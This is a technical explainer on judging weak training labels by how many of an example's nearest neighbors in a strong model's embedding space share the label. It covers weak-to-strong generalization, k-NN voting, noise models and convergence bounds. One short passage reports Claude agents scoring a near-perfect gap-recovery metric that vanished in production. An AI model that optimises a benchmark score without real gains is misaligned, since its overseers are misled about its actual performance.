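# Judging weak labels by their neighbors in a strong model's embedding space

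## How an example's neighbors can vouch for its label

Neighborhood label consistency estimates whether a training label is right when the correct answer isn't known. For each example, the method finds the other examples with the most similar internal representations in a capable pretrained model, then counts how many have the same label. For example, if a small model has labeled a set of film reviews, a "positive" label looks correct when the review's ten nearest neighbors are also labeled "positive", but is probably wrong when nine of the ten are labeled "negative".

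A *weak label* is a label from a fallible source, such as a small model, a rule or a hurried annotator. That source is the *weak supervisor*. The *strong model* is the more capable model that supplies the representations. Often it is also the model to be trained on the labels, in which case it may learn any that are wrong.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Much of the interest in this problem within AI safety goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They were worried that people will have to supervise models whose work they cannot properly judge, such as a million lines of intricate code. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they fine-tuned a much larger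 model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the true labels and used its performance as the ceiling for the student.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a test score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

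Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. Part of the shortfall comes from students imitating their supervisors. Students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors.

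Performance gap recovered (PGR) is still the standard measure, but it can be misleading. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 on the same pair, but the gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

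One remedy for imitation is to train only on the weak labels that are likely to be right, which can raise accuracy substantially. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter student on multiple-choice answers from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 74.7% accuracy with randomly chosen weak labels, barely above its 73.8% without training. It reached 80.9% with the labels that a small "trust" network scored highest, against 81.2% with true labels. The trust network has to learn from examples with known answers. These can come from a different dataset, but the network's scores became less reliable when the format of the task changed. Counting neighbors requires no known answers, but it does require a strong model that places examples of the same class close together.

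### What the strong model already represents

Burns and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to pretraining. In their view, the strong model already has a usable representation of the task, and the weak labels only have to indicate which of its many concepts the supervisor is labeling. They call a concept *salient* to the model if the model already has a usable representation of it. The *saliency hypothesis* is that weak supervision works well only where the concept is salient.

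Burns and colleagues used a linear probe as one possible gauge of saliency. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the frozen model's internal numbers. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, and full fine-tuning on true labels averaged 82%. So the model's final layer held much of each concept in linear form, but not all of it. They also warned that their setup may make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, because the pretraining text probably contained human answers to very similar questions and would contain no such examples of a superhuman skill.

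Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They took 154 snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, saved during pretraining, and trained each on weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest snapshots failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then their accuracy leveled off. In one setting, the accuracy of a linear probe on the snapshot accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's performance. This fits the hypothesis, but the figure is less striking because the student was itself a linear layer on a frozen model, so its score and the probe's measured the same features.

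A good probe result is not enough for a method that counts neighbors. A probe can find the one direction in which positive and negative reviews differ and ignore every other direction, while a distance adds up the differences in all of them. If most of what separates two reviews inside the model is genre, length and the names of actors, the nearest neighbors of a negative review of a western will be other reviews of westerns, both positive and negative. Those neighbors are useless for checking the review's label, even though a probe can read sentiment from the model. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) had to guard against this problem in *DC-W2S*, where they used neighborhoods to grade machine-made judgments on steps of biological reasoning. Steps with similar wording could be about unrelated biology, so they accepted as neighbors only steps that also concerned similar genes.

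### Embeddings, neighbors, scores and flags

An *embedding* is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input, usually read from one of its layers. Two common measures for comparing embeddings are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. The choice of measure matters only when the vectors vary in length. If they all have length 1, for example, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures pick the same neighbors.

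The *k nearest neighbors* of an example are the k other examples closest to it by the chosen measure. Its neighborhood label consistency is the share of those k that have the same label as the example. Usually k is small. Chan and colleagues used 20, but their neighborhood score is different. It averages how much several weak supervisors agreed with one another on each neighbor, so an example can score high even if its label contradicts all of its neighbors' labels.

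Consistency is a score between 0 and 1. Deciding whether to *flag* a label, meaning to treat it as wrong, requires a further rule. The simplest is the *k-NN vote*, which flags an example when the most common label among its neighbors differs from its own. With two classes and an odd k, this flags every example with a consistency below one half. With more classes, an example can pass the vote with a lower consistency than that. For instance, if three of its ten neighbors share its label and the other seven all have different labels, it passes with a consistency of only 0.3. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) offers both a vote and a ranking in its SimiFeat detector. The ranking sorts the examples that share a given label by a neighbor-based score, then flags the lowest-scoring ones until the number flagged reaches an estimate of how many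 are wrong.

### Wilson's editing rule

Checking labels by a vote of their neighbors is much older than the embeddings. Wilson (1972) described such a procedure in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, with problems like handwritten characters and hand-sent Morse code in mind. For each stored sample, the procedure finds the k nearest others by Euclidean distance and deletes the sample if its class disagrees with their majority. A new input then gets the class of the nearest remaining sample. Wilson calculated the error rate for two classes distributed as bell curves centered four standard deviations apart. With k = 3 and unlimited data, it would be only about 10% above the lowest that any rule could achieve. Larger values of k brought little further improvement.

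In Wilson's analysis, however, every label was correct. The two classes overlapped, and editing removed the samples that fell on the other class's side. The rule cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an atypical example. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) describes how editing tends to keep the points deep inside a class and remove those near its borders. Editing weak labels this way will probably remove some hard examples whose labels were right.

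Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, applied Wilson's rule to 870,514 apps, using descriptive data about each app and no embedding model. The labels recorded whether an app had disappeared from the store, which is only a rough guide to whether it broke the store's rules. The five-neighbor vote flagged 232,125 apps, and a model trained without them was slightly worse at predicting removals. This supports the paper's description of a flag as "a suspicion, not a verdict", but it doesn't prove the flags wrong, because the test labels had the same flaw as the training labels.

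### Kinds of error and how to count the catches

A *corrupted label* is one that differs from the true label, and the *noise rate* is the share of labels that are corrupted. How easily neighbors expose the errors depends on how those errors arise. Under *symmetric noise*, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, as when one film review in five is flipped at random. Under *class-dependent noise*, the chance depends on the true class. For example, a supervisor may often label negative reviews as positive but rarely label positive ones as negative. Under *instance-dependent noise*, the chance depends on the individual input, as when a small model labels plain reviews well but gets most sarcastic ones wrong. Burns and colleagues classed their weak supervisors' errors as instance-dependent and considered them much harder to deal with than symmetric noise.

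When a researcher does have the true labels, for testing, three numbers describe how well a detector found the corrupted ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged labels that really are wrong. *Recall* is the share of wrong labels that the detector flagged. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the noise rate. A detector that flags every label has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the noise rate e, so its F1 is 2e / (1 + e). That is 0.57 when 40% of labels are wrong and 0.28 when 16% are. Both rates are realistic, since Zhu and colleagues report about 16% errors in one set of crowdsourced labels for a ten-class image collection and about 40% in a set for a hundred-class one.

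The F1 score also depends on whether it is computed for the corrupted labels or the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that if 20% of labels are wrong and a detector flags nothing, its F1 is 0 for the corrupted labels and about 0.89 for the clean ones.

### Eleven neighbors

A small calculation shows why the vote can work so well. Take a two-class problem and an example with 11 neighbors, all of the same true class as the example. Each label, the example's own included, is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority of the neighbors is right when at least 6 of the 11 labels are right. Wilson's formula for the vote gives the chance of that as the sum, for i from 6 to 11, of

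C(11, i) × (1 − e)^i × e^(11 − i)

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i neighbors out of 11. At 20% noise the majority is right about 98.8% of the time, and at 40% noise about 75% of the time. If a detector flags the example whenever its label differs from the majority, the precision, recall and F1 follow directly:

| Noise rate | Majority right | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
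|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 75.3% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

At 20% noise the vote is close to perfect. At 40% its F1 is 0.71, but a third of the flags are false alarms and the score is only modestly better than that of flagging every example. Raising the number of neighbors to 101 would make the majority right about 98% of the time even at 40% noise, but only if all 101 belong to the example's class. That becomes less likely as the search reaches farther.

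The calculation assumes that neighbors share the same true label. Zhu and colleagues call this property clusterability and write δ_k for the probability that an example and its k nearest neighbors do not all belong to one class. They also state formal bounds on how often the vote is right for a given δ_k. The value of δ_k depends on the embedding, and so on whether the strong model represents the concept in a way that affects the distances between examples.

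The calculation also assumes that the neighbors' errors are independent, meaning that a wrong label on one neighbor does not make a wrong label on another more likely. Random flips satisfy this assumption by construction. A weak model's errors may well violate it, because the model tends to treat similar inputs alike and a neighborhood consists of similar inputs. Suppose the small model is wrong on 20% of all reviews but on 70% of the sarcastic ones, and the strong model's embedding groups the sarcastic reviews together. Among 11 sarcastic neighbors of the same true class, the majority label is then right only about 8% of the time. The vote will flag most of the correct labels in that group and pass most of the wrong ones.

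## Theory: what a neighbor vote recovers when labels are flipped at random

The eleven-neighbor calculation works only if every neighbor belongs to the example's own class. Real neighborhoods are mixed, because classes overlap and the nearest examples are sometimes not very close. Statisticians have worked out how accurate a vote is in mixed neighborhoods, and how much accuracy it loses when some labels are flipped at random. Most of their results are for two classes, and they still assume that each label flips independently.

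### What random flips do to a neighborhood

The analysis starts from η(x), the probability that an input x has a positive true label. A rave film review might have an η of 0.99, and a lukewarm one an η of 0.5. An intermediate η can also arise because the embedding puts positive and negative reviews in the same place, even though each review has a definite label.

The best possible rule predicts "positive" wherever η is at least 1/2. It still gets some ambiguous inputs wrong, and its average error is called the *Bayes error*, R*.

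Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, assume that η changes gradually from one input to the next. Formally, they assume a *Lipschitz* condition, which means that for some constant L,

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

They then let a truly positive label flip to negative with probability τ₊, and a truly negative one flip to positive with probability τ₋, where the two probabilities add up to less than 1. An example can end up with a positive label in two ways. Either it is positive and its label did not flip, which has probability η(1 − τ₊), or it is negative and its label flipped, which has probability (1 − η)τ₋. Adding these gives the corrupted class probability:

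η̂(x) = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋) × η(x) + τ₋

With many close neighbors, the share of positive labels among them approaches η̂(x). The vote therefore converges to the right answer when η̂(x) and η(x) are on the same side of 1/2, and to the wrong answer otherwise.

### Equal flip rates

Under symmetric noise both flip rates equal τ, and the formula becomes

η̂ − 1/2 = (1 − 2τ) × (η − 1/2)

For any τ below 1/2, the two sides have the same sign, so the noise makes the majority smaller but never changes which class is in the majority. At 40% noise, an input with an η of 0.9 has an η̂ of 0.58.

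Gao and colleagues bound the expected error of a k-NN vote for k of at least 8, with n examples in d dimensions. The error is at most

R* + 2R*/√k + 2τ/((1 − 2τ)√k) + 5 × max(L, √L) × √d × (k/n)^(1/(1+d))

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Overlap between the classes | Nothing, for a given embedding |
| 2R*/√k | Luck in which true labels the neighbors have | More neighbors |
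| 2τ/((1 − 2τ)√k) | Luck in which labels flipped | More neighbors or less noise |
| 5 × max(L, √L) × √d × (k/n)^(1/(1+d)) | Neighbors too far away to have a similar η | More data or fewer neighbors |

If k grows with the dataset but more slowly than n, every term except R* shrinks to zero. If k stays fixed and the data are unlimited, the remaining excess over R* is of order 1/√k. Both statements also hold for clean labels, so symmetric noise changes the constant but not the rate. The factor τ/(1 − 2τ) is 1/3 at 20% noise, 2 at 40%, and grows without limit as the noise approaches 50%.

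These are upper bounds and can be very loose. In the eleven-neighbor calculation, R* is zero and distance plays no part, so at 20% noise the bound on the vote's error is 0.20, while the exact error is 0.012. The distance term is even looser in many dimensions. With a million examples and 100 neighbors, (k/n)^(1/(1+d)) is about 0.05 for two dimensions but 0.99 for 768, a common embedding size. The theorem guarantees nothing useful for a typical embedding. A vote may still work well, but only because of how the embedding arranges the data, which the bound doesn't take into account.

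More data do not remove the effect of label noise on the one-neighbor rule, because they bring the nearest neighbor closer without making its label less likely to have been flipped. As n grows, the rule's error approaches a value between R* + (1 − 2R*)τ and 2R* + (1 − 4R*)τ. When the classes do not overlap, both bounds equal τ, so 20% noise leads to a 20% error rate.

### Unequal flip rates

When the two rates differ, flips can turn a minority into a majority. Gao and colleagues' general bound is

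R* + Pr(A_Δ) + 1/√k + 2 × ((1 − τ₊ − τ₋)L/√d)^(d/(1+d)) × (k/n)^(1/(1+d))

The 1/√k term accounts for chance in the vote, and the last term accounts for the distance to the neighbors, as before. The new term, Pr(A_Δ), is the share of inputs where η̂ is not on the correct side of 1/2 by at least Δ. As k and n grow in the right proportion, Δ shrinks to zero, leaving A_0, the set of inputs where η̂ is on the wrong side. Gao and colleagues describe these inputs as "totally misled", and no amount of data helps a plain vote there.

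If τ₋ = 0.4 and τ₊ = 0.1, as with a supervisor biased toward "positive", then η̂ = 0.5η + 0.4, which exceeds one half whenever η exceeds 0.2.

| η | Better prediction | η̂ | What a large vote predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0.40 | negative |
| 0.1 | negative | 0.45 | negative |
| 0.3 | negative | 0.55 | positive |
| 0.45 | negative | 0.625 | positive |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.70 | positive |
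| 1 | positive | 0.90 | positive |

The vote is wrong for every η between 0.2 and 0.5 but right where η is 0 or 1, so unequal noise at these rates does harm only where the embedding mixes the classes. Where the vote is wrong, the harm shrinks as the input becomes more ambiguous. At an η of 0.3 the vote errs 70% of the time and the best rule 30%, while at 0.45 the figures are 55% and 45%.

Even when the classes are cleanly separated, some pairs of flip rates can make the majority vote wrong. With τ₋ = 0.6 and τ₊ = 0.1, the rates add up to less than 1, but η̂ is 0.6 where every example is truly negative, so the majority vote there is positive.

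### Moving the threshold

Since η̂ is a straight-line function of η, the cure is to compare it with a different number. When η is 1/2, η̂ is (1 + τ₋ − τ₊)/2, which is 0.65 in the table's example. Gao and colleagues' *Robust k-NN* estimates this threshold from the noisy labels themselves:

1. For each training example, average its own label and those of its k′ nearest neighbors, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0. This estimates η̂ at that example.
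2. Take the lowest average as the estimate of τ₋, and 1 minus the highest average as the estimate of τ₊.
3. For a new input, average the labels of its k nearest neighbors and predict by the usual majority.
4. If τ₋ is the larger estimate and the average lies between 1/2 and (1 + τ₋ − τ₊)/2, change the prediction from positive to negative. If τ₊ is larger and the average lies between (1 + τ₋ − τ₊)/2 and 1/2, change it from negative to positive.

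The estimates work because η̂ is exactly τ₋ in a region of purely negative examples and 1 − τ₊ in a purely positive region. But k′ must be large. In a purely negative region with τ₋ = 0.4, eleven labels are all negative about 0.36% of the time. Among 10,000 such examples, that would happen about 36 times, and the estimate of τ₋ would be 0.

Gao and colleagues tested the correction on twenty standard datasets, using the datasets' own features. With one flip rate at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, it raised accuracy from 64.9% to 77.2% on the splice dataset and from 80.3% to 87.1% on heart. On optdigits, where plain k-NN already reached 99.2%, it added only 0.4 points. With both rates at 0.4, there was nothing to correct, and errors in the estimated rates could lower accuracy. On ionosphere, for example, plain k-NN reached 79% and the corrected version 77%.

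Gao and colleagues' proof that Robust k-NN approaches the Bayes error applies only if the flip rates are already known. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, removed that requirement. (They also match the two estimates to the flip rates as in step 2; Gao and colleagues' printed formula swaps them.) Their proof needs four assumptions:

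- The two flip rates add up to less than 1.
- η comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 somewhere in the data.
- η varies smoothly relative to the density of the data. If only a small share μ of the data lies closer to one input than a second input does, η at the two differs by at most ω × μ^λ, for constants ω and λ.
- Few inputs are near the boundary. The share with an η within ξ of 1/2, but not exactly 1/2, is at most a constant times ξ^α.

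The proof first shows that neighbor averages are close to η̂. It then shows that the highest and lowest averages are close to the true extremes, at the price of a factor of log n, because any of the n averages could be the unlucky one. Undoing the noise to recover η multiplies these errors by at most 8/(1 − τ₊ − τ₋). The corrected rule can then go wrong only where η is within that error of 1/2, and by the fourth assumption few inputs are. The excess error falls in proportion to

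(log n / n)^(λ(α+1)/(2λ+1))

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best rate any method can guarantee, even with clean labels. It can still be slow. If η is Lipschitz and the data fill the unit cube fairly evenly, λ is 1/d, so in 768 dimensions with α = 1 the exponent is about 0.003.

A plain vote has no such guarantee. Reeve and Kabán give an example with τ₋ = 0.1 and τ₊ = 0.3 in which η is about 0.58 on a third of all inputs. There η̂ is 0.45, so a plain vote stays wrong on that third. It is also wrong on the other inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.67, and its total error remains about 7.4 percentage points above the minimum. They also prove that any method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible must fail in the same way, so the fault isn't specific to neighbor votes.

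The second assumption matters most for embeddings. Suppose again that τ₋ = 0.4 and τ₊ = 0.1, but that the embedding has no purely negative region and η never falls below 0.2. The lowest η̂ is then 0.5, so Robust k-NN estimates τ₋ as 0.5 and sets its threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.65. As a result, it predicts "negative" for every input with an η between 0.5 and 0.6. Robust k-NN cannot distinguish, from the labels alone, between classes mixed together by the embedding and noise in the supervisor's labels.

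### Flip rates that vary between inputs

A weak supervisor is usually better on some inputs than on others. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, allow for this by letting both flip rates depend on x. Write ρ₀(x) for the chance that a truly negative label flips at x, and ρ₁(x) for a truly positive one. The better class keeps its majority at x if ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) < 1 and

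(ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1) × (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))) < 1

If the two rates are equal at every input, the fraction is 0, and the noise can vary from input to input as long as it stays below one half everywhere. If the rates differ, the difference can be larger at clear-cut inputs than at borderline ones. With rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the condition fails for η between 0.2 and 0.5, which matches the table.

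A k-NN vote with growing k still approaches the Bayes error when the condition holds almost everywhere and the noise doesn't create exact ties in η̂ over a sizable part of the data. The condition fails on sarcastic reviews if the supervisor mislabels 70% of them in each class, because the two error rates add up to 1.4. It also fails for a weak model that always gives the same input the same label, because its errors then depend only on the input.

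Cannings and colleagues also split the vote's excess error into *variance*, which comes from random variation in the neighbors' labels, and *bias*, which comes from neighbors that lie too far away. For data with at least five dimensions, and under some further regularity conditions, symmetric noise at rate ρ multiplies the leading variance term by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and leaves the leading bias term unchanged. The multiplier is 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. The natural response is to use more neighbors. By their formula, that means about 1.8 times as many at 20% noise and 6 times as many at 40% in five dimensions.

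They also prove, to their surprise, that wrong labels can improve the vote. Near the boundary, the true labels are partly random. A supervisor's labels can be less random than these if its mistakes lean toward the class the input resembles. For example, a doctor may be more likely to call a malignant tumor benign when it looks benign. In one of their examples, for inputs with an η of 0.6, the supervisor mislabels 13% of the truly negative ones and 7% of the truly positive ones. As a result, 61% of its labels are positive, compared with 60% of the true labels, so the majority is slightly larger.

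How much this helps depends on a parameter h, which sets how strongly mistakes follow appearances. With a flip rate of 10% at the boundary and five dimensions, the theory predicts the excess error relative to clean labels:

| h | Excess error relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.37 |
| 0 (symmetric noise) | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 |

Simulations agreed well with the predictions for h of 1 and above, and less closely for the other two settings. The gain is small, but it means that removing every wrong label is not always the best way to prepare training data.

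### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, question whether anyone needs to treat noisy labels specially at all. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal at each input by its *relative signal strength*. With two classes, this is

(η̂(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative

Under symmetric noise, the strength equals 1 − 2τ everywhere. In the example with rates of 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.8 where η is 1, 0.2 where η is 0, and 0 at every misled input. With more classes, the measure takes the most likely class's lead over each alternative under noise, divides it by the same lead without noise, and keeps the smallest ratio. If the true class is certain and the noisy labels give it probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the strength is 0.3.

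Suppose the strength exceeds some κ on all but a share ε of inputs. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that with K classes and n examples, no method can guarantee an excess error below

ε × (K − 1)/K + (a constant) × 1/(κ√n)

The ε term comes from inputs where the noisy labels look the same whichever class is true, so a learner can only guess. The paper then analyzes the simplest method, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. If the available classifiers include the best one for predicting noisy labels, the chosen classifier's excess error is at most ε plus a term of order 1/(κ√n), apart from logarithms and a factor for how flexible the classifiers are. This is close to the best guarantee that any method can have.

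*Robust k-NN* recovers exactly the inputs that mislead a plain vote. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the two analyses make different assumptions. The lower bound covers every noise pattern with a given ε and κ, including patterns chosen to make the learner fail, while *Robust k-NN* assumes that two constant flip rates apply everywhere and that pure regions exist. A method can do better than ignoring the noise only if it makes such an assumption and the assumption is correct.

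In some cases, ignoring label noise does no harm given enough data. If every input has one certain class, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that the best classifier is the same for noisy and true labels exactly when the correct label is the single most common one at each input. With ten classes, this can hold even when close to 90% of labels are wrong. If classes may overlap in any way, only symmetric noise is guaranteed to leave the best classifier unchanged, although the noise level can vary between inputs. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that with two classes, when some available classifier fits the true labels perfectly, learning while ignoring the noise is no harder under malicious label noise than under random flips.

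Large networks trained on noisy labels often memorize the errors, so these results don't make such training safe. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues instead recommend computing features with a model pretrained without the noisy labels, freezing them, and fitting a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct. They tried this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two collections of small photographs labeled by crowd workers, using features from the pretrained image model DINOv2. It beat the best methods on the public leaderboard for five of the six sets of labels. On CIFAR-100N, its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best leaderboard method. It fell short only on the noisiest CIFAR-10N set, where 40% of labels are wrong, with 95.7% compared with 96.3%. Even on that set, they estimate that the signal was zero for at most 4% of inputs.

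Much of this success is probably due to DINOv2, which was trained on a far larger collection of images. A linear classifier on raw pixels was also robust to the noise, but its accuracy was low throughout. Both the recipe and the neighbor vote need the strong model to represent the concept, but the recipe, like a probe, can work with a single informative direction.

The lower bound also applies to filtering, because filtering labels by a vote and then training on the rest is itself a learning method. Where the noisy majority is wrong, a vote removes correct labels and keeps wrong ones. Filtering helps more when the learner memorizes its training labels. In the eleven-neighbor calculation, dropping every example whose label disagrees with the majority of its neighbors cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 0.3%, or from 40% to about 18%. A learner that copies the nearest label would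 improve by roughly as much. A linear classifier on frozen features already averages over many examples and may gain little. The theory doesn't settle how much a large fine-tuned model would gain, so a fair test of any filter should include the linear classifier as a comparison.

### Judging a label that is already there

All these theorems concern the prediction of a new input's true class. A detector has a different task, because it also sees a label and must decide whether that label is wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) expresses the true label as the given label plus an unknown flip, whose probability depends on both the input and the given label. For random flips, that probability follows from Bayes' rule. The chance that a positive label is wrong is

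(1 − η)τ₋ / η̂

and the chance that a negative label is wrong is ητ₊ / (1 − η̂).

The two tasks can have very different answers. With τ₋ = 0.4 and τ₊ = 0.1 as before, most neighbors of an input with η = 0.3 are labeled positive, so a vote flags the negative labels there. But only 7% of those negative labels are wrong, compared with 51% of the positive labels, which the vote passes.

Even under symmetric noise, the cut-off for flagging a label should be lower than a majority. A positive label is more likely wrong than right only if (1 − η)τ exceeds η(1 − τ), which simplifies to η < τ. At η = τ, the expected share of neighbors with a positive label is 2τ(1 − τ), and the same holds for negative labels by symmetry. A detector should therefore flag a label when its neighborhood consistency falls below 2τ(1 − τ), which is 0.48 at 40% noise, 0.32 at 20% and about 0.10 at 5%. At 20% noise, a majority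 vote flags a label with a consistency of 0.4 even though the label is probably right.

Flagging such a label can still help training. Wilson's editing removed only correct labels, and it helped the one-neighbor rule because those labels were unrepresentative of their surroundings. The filter that detects errors most accurately is therefore not always the best one for training, and an F1 score measures only error detection.

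Small neighborhoods also make the better cut-off hard to apply. With ten neighbors and 20% noise, the cut-off falls between three and four matching labels, but the number of matching labels typically varies by about one and a half through chance alone.

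## Theory: how the embedding limits the vote

The bounds in the last section depend on how much η, the probability that the true label is positive, changes between an example and its neighbors. This change depends on the embedding. If a strong model places positive and negative reviews side by side, adding more neighbors won't make the vote reliable.

### Pure neighborhoods

Clusterability requires an example and its k nearest neighbors to have the same true class. A neighborhood is *pure* if it meets this condition, and δ_k is the probability that it doesn't.

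The condition concerns only each example's nearest neighbors. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, introduced the strict version, with δ_k = 0, and pointed out that a class may form several clusters far apart. Negative reviews of westerns can be far from negative reviews of musicals, as long as each review has other negative reviews around it.

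Zhu and colleagues use δ_k to bound the accuracy of the vote in their SimiFeat detector. Their vote counts the example's own label as well as its neighbors', which makes k + 1 labels. Take two classes, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability at most e, independently of the others. In a pure neighborhood, the vote is right whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong. So the chance that the vote is right is at least

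(1 − δ_k) × the sum, for l from 0 to k′, of C(k + 1, l) × e^l × (1 − e)^(k + 1 − l)

where k′ is the largest whole number below (k + 1)/2. Impure neighborhoods add nothing to the bound, as if the vote always failed there.

As k grows, the first factor falls because a larger neighborhood contains the smaller one and any point in it that doesn't belong. The second factor generally rises when e is below one half, because flipped labels have less effect on a vote over more labels.

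Zhu and colleagues compare 5 neighbors with 20 at 40% noise. The sum is 0.544 for k = 5 and 0.826 for k = 20, a ratio of 1.52. If δ₅ is 0.2, the larger neighborhood has the better bound only if δ₂₀ is below 0.47, since 0.8/(1 − δ₂₀) must be less than 1.52.

This comparison unfairly favors the larger neighborhood. With five neighbors, the vote has six labels, including the example's own, and they tie three to three 28% of the time. The bound counts every tie as a failure, but SimiFeat breaks ties at random and so gets half of them right. Including those correct results raises the sum for k = 5 to 0.683, and 20 neighbors then have the better bound only if δ₂₀ is below 0.34.

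On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, Zhu and colleagues found that the bound usually rose and then fell as k increased, except for a network trained on the true labels, whose neighborhoods stayed pure. They used k = 10 in their CIFAR experiments. In a pure neighborhood at 40% noise, a vote among the ten neighbors' labels and the example's own is right 75% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the example's own label is wrong. A detector that leaves out the example's own label avoids this problem.

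### Impure neighborhoods often vote correctly

A majority vote can be right even when a few neighbors belong to other classes, so the bound can be far below the vote's actual accuracy. Suppose that each of ten neighbors has a 90% chance of sharing the example's class, independently of the others, and that 20% of labels are wrong. Only 35% of neighborhoods are pure, meaning that all ten neighbors share the example's class, so the bound guarantees only 34% accuracy. Each neighbor's label matches the example's true class with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which makes the vote's actual accuracy about 96%.

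Real data show a similar gap. Only 20% of neighborhoods in the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset were pure with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Zhu and colleagues' vote still found human labeling errors with an F1 of 0.76. A high δ_k therefore doesn't rule out a useful vote. The average share of neighbors with the right class and how that share varies across the data are often more informative than δ_k.

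Estimating the overall noise rate requires less purity than judging individual labels. Zhu, Song and Liu do it with only two neighbors per example. If a share p of examples belongs to class 1, and the two classes have flip rates e₁ and e₂, all three labels in a pure group are 1 with probability

p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

Similar equations cover the other patterns of one, two and three labels. The method counts how often each pattern occurs across the dataset and solves for the flip rates. It can average over thousands of groups, whereas a vote relies on one neighborhood for each label. These estimates determine how many labels SimiFeat's ranking method flags.

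Even an example's two nearest neighbors may not share its true label if the embedding model has learned from wrong labels. Zhu, Song and Liu trained image networks until they had memorized their training labels, then measured how often an example and its two nearest neighbors all had the same true label. With correct training labels, over 99.8% of these groups did on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 40% instance-dependent noise, about 80% did on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100. This is a good reason to compute the embeddings before training the strong model on any weak labels.

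### Lost information and steep boundaries

Clusterability describes the neighborhoods an embedding produces but not why some embeddings produce better ones. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, address this by splitting the error of a k-NN vote, with correct labels, into two parts. Write R* for the lowest possible error given the original input, and R*_f for the lowest possible error given only its embedding. Then

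k-NN error − R* = (k-NN error − R*_f) + (R*_f − R*)

The last bracket is the error added by information the embedding loses. For example, if positive inputs lie near 1 and negative ones near −1, the embedding f(x) = |x| puts both near 1, and no method can separate them afterward. Rimanic and colleagues call an embedding *safe* if this added error is zero.

Safety is a weak requirement. Any embedding that gives every input a different vector is safe, because in principle one could work out the input from the vector. An embedding that placed film reviews at random would be safe as long as no two shared a point, but its neighborhoods would be useless for judging labels.

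The other bracket depends on how steeply the class probability changes across the embedding. Rimanic and colleagues measure this with a probe g, which estimates η from the embedding. Let M be the average squared difference between the probe's estimate and η, and let L_g be the probe's Lipschitz constant, or its steepest slope. With n examples and d embedding dimensions, the expected excess error is at most of order

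1/√k + L_g × (k/n)^(1/d) + M^(1/4)

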